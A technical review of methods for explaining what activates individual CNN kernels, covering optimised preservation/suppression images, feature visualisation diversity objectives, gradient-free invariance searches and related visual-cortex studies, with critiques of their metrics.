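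Zhuang and colleagues conclude from the low MSE in blocks 4 and 5 that deep kernels respond to more distinct content than kernels in the middle of the network, whose responses are harder to separate. The table supports this only weakly, because MSE depends on how large a layer's activations are. From block 3 to block 5, MSE fell about fivefold for the optimised images and between sixfold and elevenfold for the other methods, which don't try to suppress anything. Dividing by the MSE of the original photographs would have removed the effect of scale.

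SSIM has a similar problem. It comes from research on image quality, and it compares two pictures *A* and *B* within a small window, usually 11×11 values, before averaging over all windows. The usual formula, which *Understanding SSIM* (2020) examines in detail, is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

Here *μ* is the average in the window, *σ*² the variance and *σ<sub>AB</sub>* the covariance of the two pictures. The constants *C*<sub>1</sub> = (0.01*R*)² and *C*<sub>2</sub> = (0.03*R*)² prevent division by zero, and *R* is the range of possible values, such as 255 for an 8-bit image. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021), the index is 1 only if the pictures are identical.

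A feature map has no fixed range, so *R* has to be chosen, and the choice matters most where a map is close to 0. Suppose the original map is 0 throughout a window and the new one is 0.02. SSIM for that window is 0.2 if *R* is 1, but 0.96 if *R* is 10. *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts SSIM to floating-point data, also treats the constants as an issue of particular interest for such data. Zhuang and colleagues don't report the range they used.

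Windows where both maps are exactly zero count as perfect matches in SSIM, which raises the average for any kernel that responds to only a small part of the image. In block 5, where maps are 14×14, an 11×11 window fits in only 16 places, so SSIM is a coarse measure there. We also can't convert a score of 0.77 into a limit on how much two maps can differ and still count as the same. The relative error ‖*F̂<sub>i</sub>* − *F<sub>i</sub>*‖<sub>2</sub>/‖*F<sub>i</sub>*‖<sub>2</sub> would be easier to interpret, and it is already part of the preservation loss.

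Zhuang and colleagues also left out one loss at a time. With all three losses, the average SSIM was 0.84 and the MSE of the other kernels was 0.25. Without suppression, SSIM rose to 0.89, but the MSE rose more than tenfold, to 2.66. Suppressing the other kernels therefore lowered SSIM by 0.05, as one would expect if some of the content activates both the chosen kernel and others. Without the L1 penalty, SSIM was 0.82 and the MSE was 0.34. These differences in SSIM are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.17. Even without suppression, SSIM was below the original photograph's score of 1, so the L1 penalty alone probably altered the map as well.

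### Kernels that respond to colour

The clearest examples concern colour. The original picture for one first-layer kernel contained almost every colour, and the kernel's active regions included several of them. The optimised image kept only green, so Zhuang and colleagues concluded that the kernel responds only to green.

An L1 penalty that measures colour values from black can make the generated image misleading. For example, the one-pixel kernel 2*g* − *r* − *b* gives a response of 1.0 to both yellow (0.9, 1, 0.1), which has an L1 norm of 2.0, and dark green (0, 0.5, 0), whose L1 norm of 0.5 is the lowest of any colour with that response. As long as the response stays the same, the penalty will turn a yellow pixel dark green. The finished image would then make it look as if the kernel responds only to green, although the yellow activated it just as strongly.

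Another kernel responded to orange. For three photographs, both the optimised images and the deconvolution pictures contained orange, while LRP gave a less consistent mix of colours and guided backpropagation gave purple. In a synthetic picture containing all colours, the kernel was active over the red, orange and yellow regions, and both the optimised image and the deconvolution picture again showed orange. The researchers suggest that orange is the underlying colour shared by the whole active region.

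That explanation is plausible, but a simpler kernel would behave similarly. A kernel that computes red minus blue responds equally to pure red, orange and yellow. Which of these colours remains in the optimised image would then depend on the penalty and on what the other kernels in the layer respond to.

Zhuang and colleagues also studied two kernels, *a* and *b*, whose maps for the same photograph were almost identical, so enlarging the maps couldn't have told them apart. The optimised images showed completely different colours for the two kernels, while each of the other three methods produced roughly similar pictures for both. The colours stayed consistent across several more photographs and a synthetic colour picture. The optimised images are good evidence that the kernels differ, because they activate one kernel much more than the other. They are weaker evidence of which colour activated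 each kernel in the original photograph.

### Several images for one map

Zhuang and colleagues then varied *β*, the weight of the L1 penalty, while keeping the photograph and kernel the same. Different weights produced final images that looked clearly different, although their maps were almost the same as the original map. They showed this for four kernels, each from a different convolutional layer, and displayed the small remaining differences between the maps. The images for each kernel still shared some content.

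Zhuang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a kernel's activation can be robust to certain variations in the image. This robustness is useful for a classifier, because the same object can look different between photographs, but it also makes the activation harder to explain. Even after suppression, an image may contain more than the kernel needs, so they ask whether all of the remaining content contributes to the activation or only part of it. They leave the question open, and answering it requires further tests that remove or isolate parts of the content.

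The evidence for this finding consists of examples. Zhuang and colleagues don't measure how different the images are or report an SSIM for each value of *β*. For two of the four kernels, they also stretched the images' contrast to make the content easier to see. Some of the visible difference may therefore be in brightness, since a heavier penalty favours darker images. Darkening can't explain all of it, because dimming the whole image would normally weaken the feature map too.

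Many directions of change leave a map the same, so different images can share it. *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) later measured how far apart the images in a search end up, working with whole layers. The experiment used 16 photographs and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For each photograph, three searches started from different noise images and ran for 2,000 steps to reproduce the photograph's features in a late layer. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns that differ only in strength and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.958 between the features found and the target features. It averaged only 0.101 between the images from different starts, and 0.035 between those images and the original photographs.

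So the searches matched the target features quite well but ended at almost unrelated images. However, cosine similarity doesn't measure overall strength, and searches that start from noise may differ mainly in their noise. Changing *β* is a more limited way to look for variety than some other methods, which reward images for differing from one another, because the loss here includes no such reward.

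### Content that suppression misses or replaces

Suppression can only act on content that activates another kernel in the layer. Block 5 of VGG-16 has fewer values than the image, so some changes to the image leave all its maps the same. Irrelevant content introduced by such changes doesn't affect *L<sub>s</sub>*. The L1 penalty may still remove it, but that penalty depends only on pixel values, not on whether the content is relevant.

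The opposite problem arises when several kernels respond to the same content, because suppressing the other kernels may remove something the chosen kernel did respond to. The L1 norm allows a few high values in the other maps, but each one still adds to the loss. Suppose a layer has two one-pixel kernels, where *p* computes 0.5*r* + *g* and *q* computes *r*. An orange pixel (1, 0.5, 0) produces a response of 1.0 in both. If we preserve *p* and suppress *q*, the best result is pure green (0, 1, 0), which keeps *p* at 1.0, reduces *q* to 0, and has a lower L1 norm than the orange pixel. But half of *p*'s response to the orange pixel came from red, which the search removed and compensated for by doubling the green.

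If we preserve *q* instead, the best result is pure red. The two kernels would then appear to respond to completely different colours, although red contributed to both responses. The same could have happened with the pair of kernels Zhuang and colleagues studied. None of their losses compares the new image with the original pixels, so the search can replace content as well as remove it. A simple way to check for this is to compare the finished image with the photograph and look for an explanation for any colour or texture that became stronger.

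Deep kernels can share much of their content. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) traced one kernel's activation at a time back to a picture, using learned corrections between the stages of the network. The pictures for individual deep kernels kept the overall scene but differed in texture, colour and which regions they emphasised. A single shared pattern accounted for 77.4% of their energy (the sum of squared values) in one combination of network and dataset, and 95.9% in another.

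The percentages describe pictures made by this method and don't measure what share of a kernel's activation comes from common content. Shu trained the corrections so that a weighted sum of the pictures would reproduce the input image, which may itself make each picture more likely to contain the whole scene. With untrained corrections, the reconstructions resembled the input much less. If deep kernels do depend on so much common content, suppression would tend to remove part of what activates them.

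### Heatmaps as input images

Feeding heatmaps back into the network is a questionable way to compare explanations. Zhuang and colleagues optimised their images to preserve one feature map and suppress the others, then scored all methods on how well they did this. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP are meant to mark influential pixels instead. A heatmap could mark the right pixels and still be a poor input image, because the network was not trained on anything like it.

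Heatmaps also have no natural brightness scale. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) rescale heatmap values for display in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every input value halves every feature map. This would change both SSIM and MSE, even though the heatmap still marks the same pixels in the same proportions. A fair test would at least choose the best scale for each heatmap before computing the scores.

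The orange kernel also suggests that an explanation can be correct despite a low score. Deconvolution indicated the same colour as the optimised images in every example, although its average SSIM was at most 0.58 in every block.

However, other work gives reasons to distrust guided backpropagation and deconvolution. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a three-layer network with random weights and enough kernels, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class score it starts from. Max-pooling makes deconvolution behave similarly. In a trained VGG-16, both methods gave almost the same picture for different classes. These results concern class scores, but they are consistent with the heatmaps barely distinguishing kernels *a* and *b*.

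### Later methods

Later methods have tried other ways to connect a feature with a particular photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also starts from the photograph, but makes the chosen response stronger instead of preserving it. With *f* for that response and *h* for the activations of an early layer, it looks for an image *x̂* that maximises

$$f(\tau(\hat x))-\lambda\,\|h(\tau(\hat x))-h(\tau(x))\|$$

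where *τ* is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The second term keeps the new image close to the original in the early layer, and there is no suppression of other kernels. Measuring the distance in pixels instead allowed no meaningful changes, while a very deep layer let new objects appear across the picture.

The researchers tested whether these images help people predict a feature's response. Participants saw two similar photographs and picked the one they thought activated the feature strongly. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% when shown the photographs that activate the feature most, and 58.4% when shown accentuated images. The advantage for accentuated images was statistically significant across features (*p* = 0.021) but small in practice.

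Strengthening a response can also add content that wasn't in the photograph. When the researchers strengthened the school bus class's response to a photograph of an iguana, bus features appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They recommend using an attribution map to hide changes in regions that didn't contribute to the original response. *VITAL* (2025) instead tries to reduce irrelevant patterns by matching the feature statistics of real photographs and using relevance scores to select information. In two user studies, the resulting images were easier to interpret, but matching these statistics can't by itself show which content caused a particular activation.

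Shu, whose work on ResNet-18 and other networks also measured the searches that start from noise, gives the most direct alternative to searching for matches. Since many images match the same features, Shu argues for also using the computation that produced those features from the original photograph. The method traces the selected activation backwards through the network's derivatives at that photograph and estimates the input to each stage with correction matrices fitted in advance on other images. It works for a single kernel and takes 0.139 seconds per query, compared with 24.4 seconds for the search.

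This gives one answer instead of many, but much of it comes from the original photograph. In a test on ResNet-18, Shu combined the full features of photograph A with the derivatives from photograph B. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A. Pictures for different single kernels varied, with an average similarity of 0.497, so the chosen kernel has some influence. But the striped ball's presence in such a picture isn't enough to show that the kernel responded to both the orange and the stripes.

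## Searching for the most different images that keep the response

Zhuang and colleagues produced several images for one feature map by varying a penalty weight, but finding out how much an image can change without changing a kernel's response requires the most different images that keep that response. The best-developed methods for this preserve a single unit's response instead of a whole map, and they usually start from a response close to the unit's maximum.

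### Why repeated runs find too little variety

Repeating activation maximisation from several random starting images, the obvious approach, doesn't work well. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that Erhan and colleagues usually got the same image whichever start they used.

The reason is easiest to see in a complex cell, a neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A complex cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation regardless of their phase, which is the position of the dark and bright bands. A simple cell responds strongly at only one phase.

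Let *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> be two striped patches, shifted against each other by a quarter of a period. Treat them as perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that *x* = cos *φ* · *g*<sub>1</sub> + sin *φ* · *g*<sub>2</sub> is the same patch at phase *φ*. A simple model of a complex cell adds the squared responses of two filters:

$$a(x)=(g_1\cdot x)^2+w\,(g_2\cdot x)^2=\cos^2\varphi+w\sin^2\varphi$$

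If *w* is 1, the response is 1 at every phase. If the two filters are slightly unequal and *w* is 0.8, the response never falls below 0.8. But gradient ascent follows even a gentle slope to the top, so almost every run ends at 0° or 180°, which are the same stripes with dark and bright swapped. Someone who saw only these images would be unlikely to realize that the cell responds strongly at every other phase.

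*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a model complex cell that pools many simple cells. The cell's response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase, but only one image produced the maximum, and four of six ordinary runs returned that image.

Starting from random images tends to give too little variety when the goal is to maximise a response, but when the goal is to match one, it can give variety that reveals nothing about the kernel. Shu's searches, for example, ended at almost unrelated images that may have differed mainly in their noise.

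### Starting from clusters of photographs

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the starting images more carefully. They took about 1,300 training photographs of one class, described each by its activations in a late layer, and arranged them on a two-dimensional chart with similar photographs close together. They then divided the chart into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest to each cluster's centre, and used each average as the starting image for one run of activation maximisation.

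For the "bell pepper" unit of a network similar to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, this gave images of a single red pepper on white, several yellow ones, and green ones on a plant or a cutting board. For the "grocery store" unit, it gave rows of produce and a shop front. The method also works for units in hidden layers. For these, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most.

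These images can only show variety that the photographs already contain. If every photograph that activates a kernel is both orange and striped, so is every starting image. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, so ten images don't mean that a unit responds to ten separate features.

*Feature Visualization* instead generates several images at once and adds a term that increases as the images become more different. For each image, it computes a Gram matrix *G*, whose entry for kernels *i* and *j* is the product of their two maps, summed over all positions. The added term is the negative cosine similarity between the matrices of each pair of images. The resulting images showed that a unit that seemed to detect dog heads responded mainly to fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which makes it polysemantic.

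The article also warns that the diversity term can add unrelated content, such as eyes. Gram matrices sum over positions, which discards where a pattern is, so shifting a set of stripes leaves the matrix almost unchanged. The diversity term would therefore give hardly any reward for showing the different phases a complex cell responds to.

### An objective with three terms

Cadena and colleagues also optimise a batch of *n* images together, starting from white noise. For unit *k*, they maximise

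$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_k(x_i)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\ne j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term adds up the unit's responses *y<sub>k</sub>* to the images. In the second term, *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a network that learned from small photographs to predict each pixel from the ones before it. This term discourages patterns that would be unlikely in a photograph. The researchers also fixed the overall contrast of the images, because otherwise the search could raise the response by making the same pattern stronger.

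The third term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Cadena and colleagues measure the distance *d* between two images as the straight-line distance between their activations in the preceding convolutional layer. At each step, this term pushes apart whichever two images are closest.

Maximising the average distance would work less well, because the search could increase it by gathering the images into two groups. Suppose a unit keeps its response at any brightness from 0 to 1 and the batch has six images. Three black and three white images have an average distance of 0.6. Six images at brightness 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 cover the range much better, but their average distance is 0.47. The smallest distance is 0 for the two groups and 0.2 for the even spread, so maximising it leads to the even spread.

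Cadena and colleagues make this argument with the phases of a complex cell. Phases form a ring, so six images have an average phase difference of 108° whether they are spread evenly or gathered in two equal piles at opposite phases. The paper's claim that the even spread has a lower average distance for more than four images therefore isn't quite right. The smallest difference is still the better measure, since it is 0° for the piles and 60° for the even spread.

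Increasing the weight *λ* makes the images more varied but tends to lower their activation. Cadena and colleagues tried eleven values, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48, and for each unit kept the largest one at which the average response stayed above a threshold. For the model complex cell, the threshold was 80% of the maximum, because that was the lowest response within its range of phases. With *λ* = 2, the six images spread evenly over all phases. For units in trained networks, they chose 90% after looking at how the images changed as *λ* increased.

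An average can hide a weak image. If five images reach 98% of the maximum and the sixth only 50%, the batch still averages 90%. Anyone who uses this method to support an explanation should check each image separately.

### Textures and shapes in VGG-19

The main tests used VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers instead of VGG-16's 13. In conv3_1, the first layer of the third block, each of the 256 kernels has a receptive field of 24×24 pixels. Cadena and colleagues generated images of exactly this size, so each kernel produced a single value.

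The diversity term at least doubled the smallest distance between images for every kernel in this layer, and increased it up to 100 times for some, while the average response fell by no more than 10%. The distances grew much less in a network with the same architecture but random weights. Much of this tolerance therefore comes from training, though any network has some free directions.

The factor of 100 compares the final distance with the distance in a batch without the diversity term. That baseline distance can be very small if several runs end at nearly the same image, so a large factor may partly reflect how similar those images were. The distance is also computed from the activations of the preceding layer, so it doesn't directly measure how different the images look.

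The images suggest two kinds of tolerance. One kernel responded to a dark grid on a brighter background. The background could be any colour, and the grid could shift or rotate, but its scale and the colour of its lines mattered. Cadena and colleagues call such units texture detectors. Another kernel, which they call a shape detector, responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The shape could vary in size and colour, but not in position.

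They devised a measurement for each kind. To test for texture, they optimised an image twice as large as the receptive field so that every crop of it would activate the unit as strongly as possible. They divided the average response to these crops by the average response to the diverse images. The ratio is high for a texture detector, because any part of the texture activates it, and low for a shape detector, because most crops have the shape in the wrong place or cut it off.

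To test for tolerance to small deformations, they blended the six diverse images in pairs, into 15 blends, and restored the original contrast. Blending two differently placed grids destroys the texture, so a texture detector's response drops considerably. Blending two images for a shape detector usually gives another version of the same shape, so the response stays high. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, especially in the third block, whereas a perfect complex cell would score high on both.

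A texture detector's tolerance to image changes extends from one unit to a whole feature map more readily than a shape detector's. The network applies the same weights everywhere, so if a kernel responds to stripes at any phase, shifting all the stripes on the orange ball by half a period should leave the map almost unchanged over the ball's interior. With a shape detector, a slightly larger circle may still activate the unit at the circle's centre, but it also changes the input to the neighbouring units, whose receptive fields overlap.

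ResNet-50 gave a different result. In early layers with receptive fields of similar size, the images at the 90% threshold were less diverse on average, and almost no units behaved like texture detectors. Many units still responded strongly to blends of two images, which suggests that they tolerate small deformations. The two networks learned from the same photographs and classify them about equally well, yet their kernels at similar depths tolerate different changes, so findings about kernels in one network may not hold for another. Comparing only two networks doesn't show which difference in their design is responsible.

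### Searching without gradients

Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method that Tausani and colleagues introduced, doesn't use gradients. It needs only the activations that an image produces, so it also works when a researcher has no access to the network's weights, or when the "network" is a living brain. Let *x*\* be the reference image, *a* the response of the target unit, and *h* the representation in which images should differ, either the pixels or the activations of an earlier layer. The method pursues two goals:

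$$\text{maximise }\|h(x)-h(x^*)\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{minimise }|a(x)-a(x^*)|$$

One run goes through these steps:

1. Draw 50 random codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Turn each code into an image with a generator, a network that learned from natural images.
3. Show the images to the test network, and record the response *a* and the representation *h*.
4. Rank the images by how well they meet both goals.
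5. Use the best 30% to decide where to draw the next 50 codes, and repeat up to 500 times.

The fifth step uses the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, which adjusts the average and spread of the codes after each round. The ranking uses Pareto fronts. An image belongs to the first front if no other image is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Suppose image A is at distance 250 and changes the response by 10%, B is at distance 200 with a change of 20%, and C is at distance 270 with a change of 30%. B is not in the first front because A is more distant and changes the response less. A and C are both in it because C is more distant but A changes the response less. Within a front, the image whose response is closest to the reference ranks first.

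This ranking avoids having to choose a weight like *λ*, but a front contains many compromises between distance and response, and someone still has to pick one. Tausani and colleagues analysed only the last image in the final front of each run.

They also ran the search with each goal alone. When it only had to preserve the response, it found images no further from the reference than the random images it started with, much as repeated activation maximisation would. The large distances therefore depended on explicitly rewarding difference. Maximising distance alone produced images unrelated to the unit.

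### How much of the response was left

Tausani and colleagues used this search for the 77 class-score units of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The images they call invariant lost 34% of the reference's response at an average pixel distance of 271. Reversing both goals of the search produced images close to the reference that destroyed the response. Even the most extreme rotations, shifts and scalings of the reference were closer to it than the invariant images were, and they lost more of the response.

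With a 34% loss in response, these images would fall well short of Cadena and colleagues' 90% threshold, and they would count as matching only if the tolerance were about a third or more. They do show that very different images can still activate a unit strongly, since most of them produced a response in the top 0.1% of responses to natural photographs.

Many runs also stopped before reaching their target, which was for at least 90% of the current images to activate the unit as much as the best of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A run ended when it met this target or after 500 rounds. The table gives the share of runs that reached the 500-round limit and their average response as a fraction of the response to the best photograph.

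| What the search changed | Adversarially trained: runs at the limit | Their response | Standard: runs at the limit | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 63% | 0.85 | 87% | 0.77 |
| Middle layer | 36% | 0.91 | 33% | 0.96 |
| Deep layer | 21% | 0.93 | 6% | 0.96 |

The response and the distance had levelled off on average by then, so more rounds might not have helped much. Even a run that ended early had not necessarily preserved the response to the reference, because the target was the unit's response to the photograph that activated it most. The reference was an image optimised to activate the unit, and the 34% loss implies that it did so considerably more than any photograph. Tausani and colleagues repeated the search using ten photographs as references for each of 12 units, and again found distant images that activated the units strongly. This version is more relevant to explaining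 a kernel's response to a photograph.

For one unit, the researchers also used 500 images for each layer they changed to estimate how many independent ways the images varied. A method that allows for curved sets gave between 10 and 30 dimensions. This is compatible with the count of at least 150,527 directions that leave a single unit's response unchanged, because the generator can only produce images that its 4,096 numbers describe, the search looks for distant images instead of all matches, and 500 images are too few to reveal thousands of dimensions.

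### Pixels, middle layers and deep layers

When Tausani and colleagues maximised distance in pixels, brightness changed most, and sometimes the size of the object changed too. Maximising distance in a middle layer mostly changed texture, while maximising it in a deep layer mostly changed pose and sometimes the number of objects. A simple classifier could tell from an image's pixels which of the three distances had been maximised. Its accuracy was near-perfect for the standard network and over 80% for the adversarially trained one, compared with 33% for guessing.

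It makes sense that searching by pixel distance leads to changes in brightness. The largest possible distance between two images of this size is the square root of 150,528, or about 388, which is the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. A distance of 271 is 70% of that. A mid-grey image is at most 194 from any other, so to be 271 apart, both the reference and the new image need many pixels that are close to black or white.

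Units in intermediate convolutional layers are more relevant to what activates a kernel. Tausani and colleagues tested 50 units in each of two such layers, maximising distance in pixels. In the adversarially trained network, 88% and 89% of runs in the two layers reached the target response. In the standard network, 67% did in the earlier layer and 27% in the later one. The images tended to share a consistent pattern in one region while the rest varied, and they regard that region as the feature the unit detects.

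Part of this is due to the receptive field alone. The formula for receptive fields gives 91×91 pixels for a unit in the earlier of the two layers, so about five sixths of the image can't affect it. The search can change that area freely, so a clear boundary around the stable region partly shows where the receptive field ends. Only the variation within those 91×91 pixels gives information about the feature.

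They also applied the method to two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among all the patches from the first layer on. Changing pixels again mainly affected brightness. Middle and deep layers gave very similar images, unlike in ResNet-50.

Twenty-five people tried to recognise the images. Each saw 540 pictures, including photographs, optimised references and invariant images for both versions of ResNet-50. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose one of 12 categories such as "goldfish" or "cup". Overall, people recognised the invariant images from the adversarially trained network much better than those from the standard one. For the adversarially trained network, they did best when the search had changed pixels and worst when it had changed a deep layer. For the standard network, the deep-layer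 images were the easiest to recognise.

Other networks showed a similar pattern when they classified the same kinds of images. Adversarially trained networks recognised 94% of the pixel-based images and 89% of the deep-layer images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50. For the standard ResNet-50, the figures were 22% and 64%. Guessing would be right 8% of the time.

The optimised reference images wouldn't have revealed this. People recognised the adversarially trained network's reference images about as well as photographs, so its units seemed to respond to much the same things as people do. That agreement weakened on the more distant images. However, the test relies on class-score units having names, such as "cup", that participants can choose from. A kernel in the middle of a network has no such name, and an image that nobody recognises could still clearly show the stripes that activate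 it.

### The same search in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use similar methods to find how an image can change while a visual neuron still responds strongly. They can't calculate a gradient through a brain, so they train a network to predict each neuron's response and use it to search for images. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs. For each neuron, they generated 20 images whose pixels differed as much as possible, while keeping the network's predicted response to each image at or above 85% of the response to the best image. They then showed such images to the same mice.

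For the 500 neurons in this test, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than the model predicted. The researchers made control images by changing the best image in random directions. These controls were closer to the best image than any of the 20 images were, but the response to them was only 55% as strong as the response to the 20. For photographs at a similarly short distance, it was 63%. The response therefore depended more on the direction of the change than on its size.

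Many neurons had a receptive field divided into two parts. One part could contain any crop of a certain texture, while the other had to contain a fixed pattern. Images made entirely from crops of a texture produced only 31% of the response to the 20 images, while images with both parts produced 86%. So a neuron can tolerate a change in one part of its receptive field but not in another, and a single label such as "texture detector" would leave out this difference.

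A batch of 20 images can still leave gaps, and blending images doesn't always fill them. *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues, 2022) explains this for the complex cell. The image halfway between two striped patches of opposite phase is flat grey and doesn't activate the cell at all. The images that keep the response lie on a ring, and a straight line between opposite points on the ring leaves it.

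Baroni and colleagues therefore train a small network to generate the whole ring. The network takes a pixel's position and an extra number *z*, and outputs that pixel's brightness. Changing *z* gives a different image. The training rewards a strong response, similar images for neighbouring values of *z* and different images for distant ones. For model complex cells, the learned *z* matched phase almost perfectly.

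*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to compare neurons. The method shifts, rotates, scales or shears all of one neuron's images together to activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. If the second neuron responds strongly to the whole set, it tolerates at least the same changes as the first. The first neuron may not respond strongly to all of the second neuron's images, however. For example, a complex cell responds strongly to the one image that best activates a simple cell, but the simple cell responds weakly to most of the complex cell's images.

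Among 100 macaque neurons, this gave five groups, and the two largest were simple and complex cells. The sets also activated the same neurons in a second model with a different architecture, 89% as strongly as that model's own sets did. The researchers haven't yet tested the groups in animals, and they only looked for sets that a single number can describe.

### Choosing the settings for one kernel

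When a network's weights are available, a gradient search is usually more practical for studying a kernel. It can adjust every pixel directly, and it handles a map of 784 values as easily as a single value because the loss combines them into one number. Stretch-and-Squeeze searches without gradients, and a full run tests 25,000 images in about two minutes on one graphics card. But this kind of search depends on a generator, because the running time of its algorithm, CMA-ES, grows with the square of the number of values it searches over. Searching 150,528 pixel values instead of the 4,096 values in the generator's code would take more than 1,300 times as long.

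To look for matching images with Cadena and colleagues' objective, one would have to change its first term, which always rewards a stronger response. With *F* for the kernel's map and *F*<sub>0</sub> for its map of the original photograph, a suitable loss to minimise is

$$L=\sum_{i}\frac{\|F(x_i)-F_0\|^2}{\|F_0\|^2}-\alpha\sum_{i}\log P(x_i)-\lambda\min_{i\ne j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

The photograph can be a fixed member of the batch, so that the other images have to differ from it as well as from each other. Neither Cadena and colleagues nor Tausani and colleagues tested this version, so the distances they found for single units may not apply to whole maps.

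The second term, or whatever else keeps the images natural, affects which matches the search can find. A strong constraint makes the images more realistic, but *Feature Visualization* points out that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the model of natural images. Tausani and colleagues avoided the most realistic generators because these might add photographic detail that early and middle layers don't respond to. Even so, their generator left fine patterns out of the images for the standard network. These patterns usually appear when one maximises the network's units, and they help activate those units.

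The distance measure should fit the question. To find out whether the ball's orange colour matters, one could reward differences in average colour. Rewarding pixel distance might just produce a darker ball, and a Gram matrix would hardly change if the stripes moved. Trying more than one measure is also useful. Ding and colleagues got similar images when they replaced pixel distance with a distance in the responses of many neurons, which makes it less likely that the measure itself produced the result.

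These studies accepted responses from 90% of the maximum down to about two thirds of the reference. If every value in a feature map fell by 34%, the relative error of the map would be 0.34. A user who wants the error to stay below 0.1 will find less variety, by an amount that depends on the kernel. Running the search with several values of *λ* and reporting the distance reached at each level of error is therefore more informative than reporting one set of images at one threshold.

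## Telling invariance in the kernel from other causes

Suppose a search returns two images that produce the same activation map in a block 4 kernel as the photograph of the striped ball. The ball is grey in one and orange with wider stripes in the other. Invariance to colour and stripe width would explain this, but so would several other causes, including the search settings. The table lists five possible causes, and more than one can apply to the same pair of images.

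| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| An invariance learned in training | Make the same change in other photographs | The trained kernel's map stays within the tolerance, and the maps of random kernels don't |
| Directions the architecture discards | Repeat the search with random weights | The images differ just as much |
| A polysemantic kernel | Cluster the images by the earlier kernels that drive the response | Separate groups with nothing in between |
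| The prior or starting image | Change each and search again | The differences change with it |
| A loose tolerance | Tighten it in steps | The images become more alike at each step |

### Tolerance, starting image and prior

A loose tolerance is the easiest cause to check. Halving the tolerance halves how far an image can move in any direction that changes the map, but doesn't limit movement in directions that leave the map unchanged. One can continue the search from the finished images while lowering the permitted relative error from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.025. If the distance between the images shrinks roughly in proportion, they differed mainly because the tolerance was loose. If it hardly shrinks, most of the difference lies in directions that barely affect the map. If the search can't reach the lower error, the result is harder to interpret because the optimiser may have got stuck.

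Content from the starting image can remain in the final image. The preservation loss has no gradient along free directions, so whatever the starting image contains in those directions stays unless another term removes it. For example, a search that starts from a photograph of a forest may end with traces of leaves around the ball. The leaves come from the photograph, but if the activation maps match, the kernel is invariant to them in this image. Other starting images would show what else it is invariant to.

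A prior such as a smoothness penalty can make all the matching images alike. Only a search with a different prior, or none, can show whether the kernel's activation depends on the features they share.

### Random weights

One can test the role of the architecture by replacing the weights of every layer up to the kernel with random values and repeating the search at the same tolerance. Cadena and colleagues found much less variety with random weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is probably fairer than drawing new ones, because it keeps the mix of large and small weights.

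This check is only suggestive, because the architecture guarantees a minimum number of free directions but the weights determine which ones they are. A trained kernel and a random one could tolerate changes of the same size, while only the trained one tolerates a change from orange to grey. It therefore helps to test a few dozen random kernels on the orange and grey balls too. If their maps change by a much larger fraction than the trained kernel's map, training is the more likely explanation for this photograph. Recolouring objects in other photographs then shows whether the invariance is general.

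### Cat faces and car fronts

A polysemantic kernel can give the same map for two images because each contains a different feature that activates it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argue that these share no subtle feature, because the images that maximise the unit's activation contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. By contrast, another unit in the same network responds to dogs' heads from any angle, and they regard it as a detector for one feature with many appearances.

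Without names for the objects, it would be hard to distinguish the two units by their matching images. A dog's head seen from the front shares few pixels with one seen from the side, so each unit would have a set of images that look very different but activate it equally. A search that rewards variety makes the units even harder to distinguish, because it favours extremes, such as a full profile and a frontal view, and may leave out the angles in between that would show how those views are connected.

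People can also see a common feature that isn't there, or miss one that is. *PURE* examined units in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the results. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks might count as one feature because both have a round dial with marks along the edge, but the birds have no obvious connection to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. Sorting the images by eye is therefore weak evidence for or against a common feature.

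### Which earlier kernels drive the response

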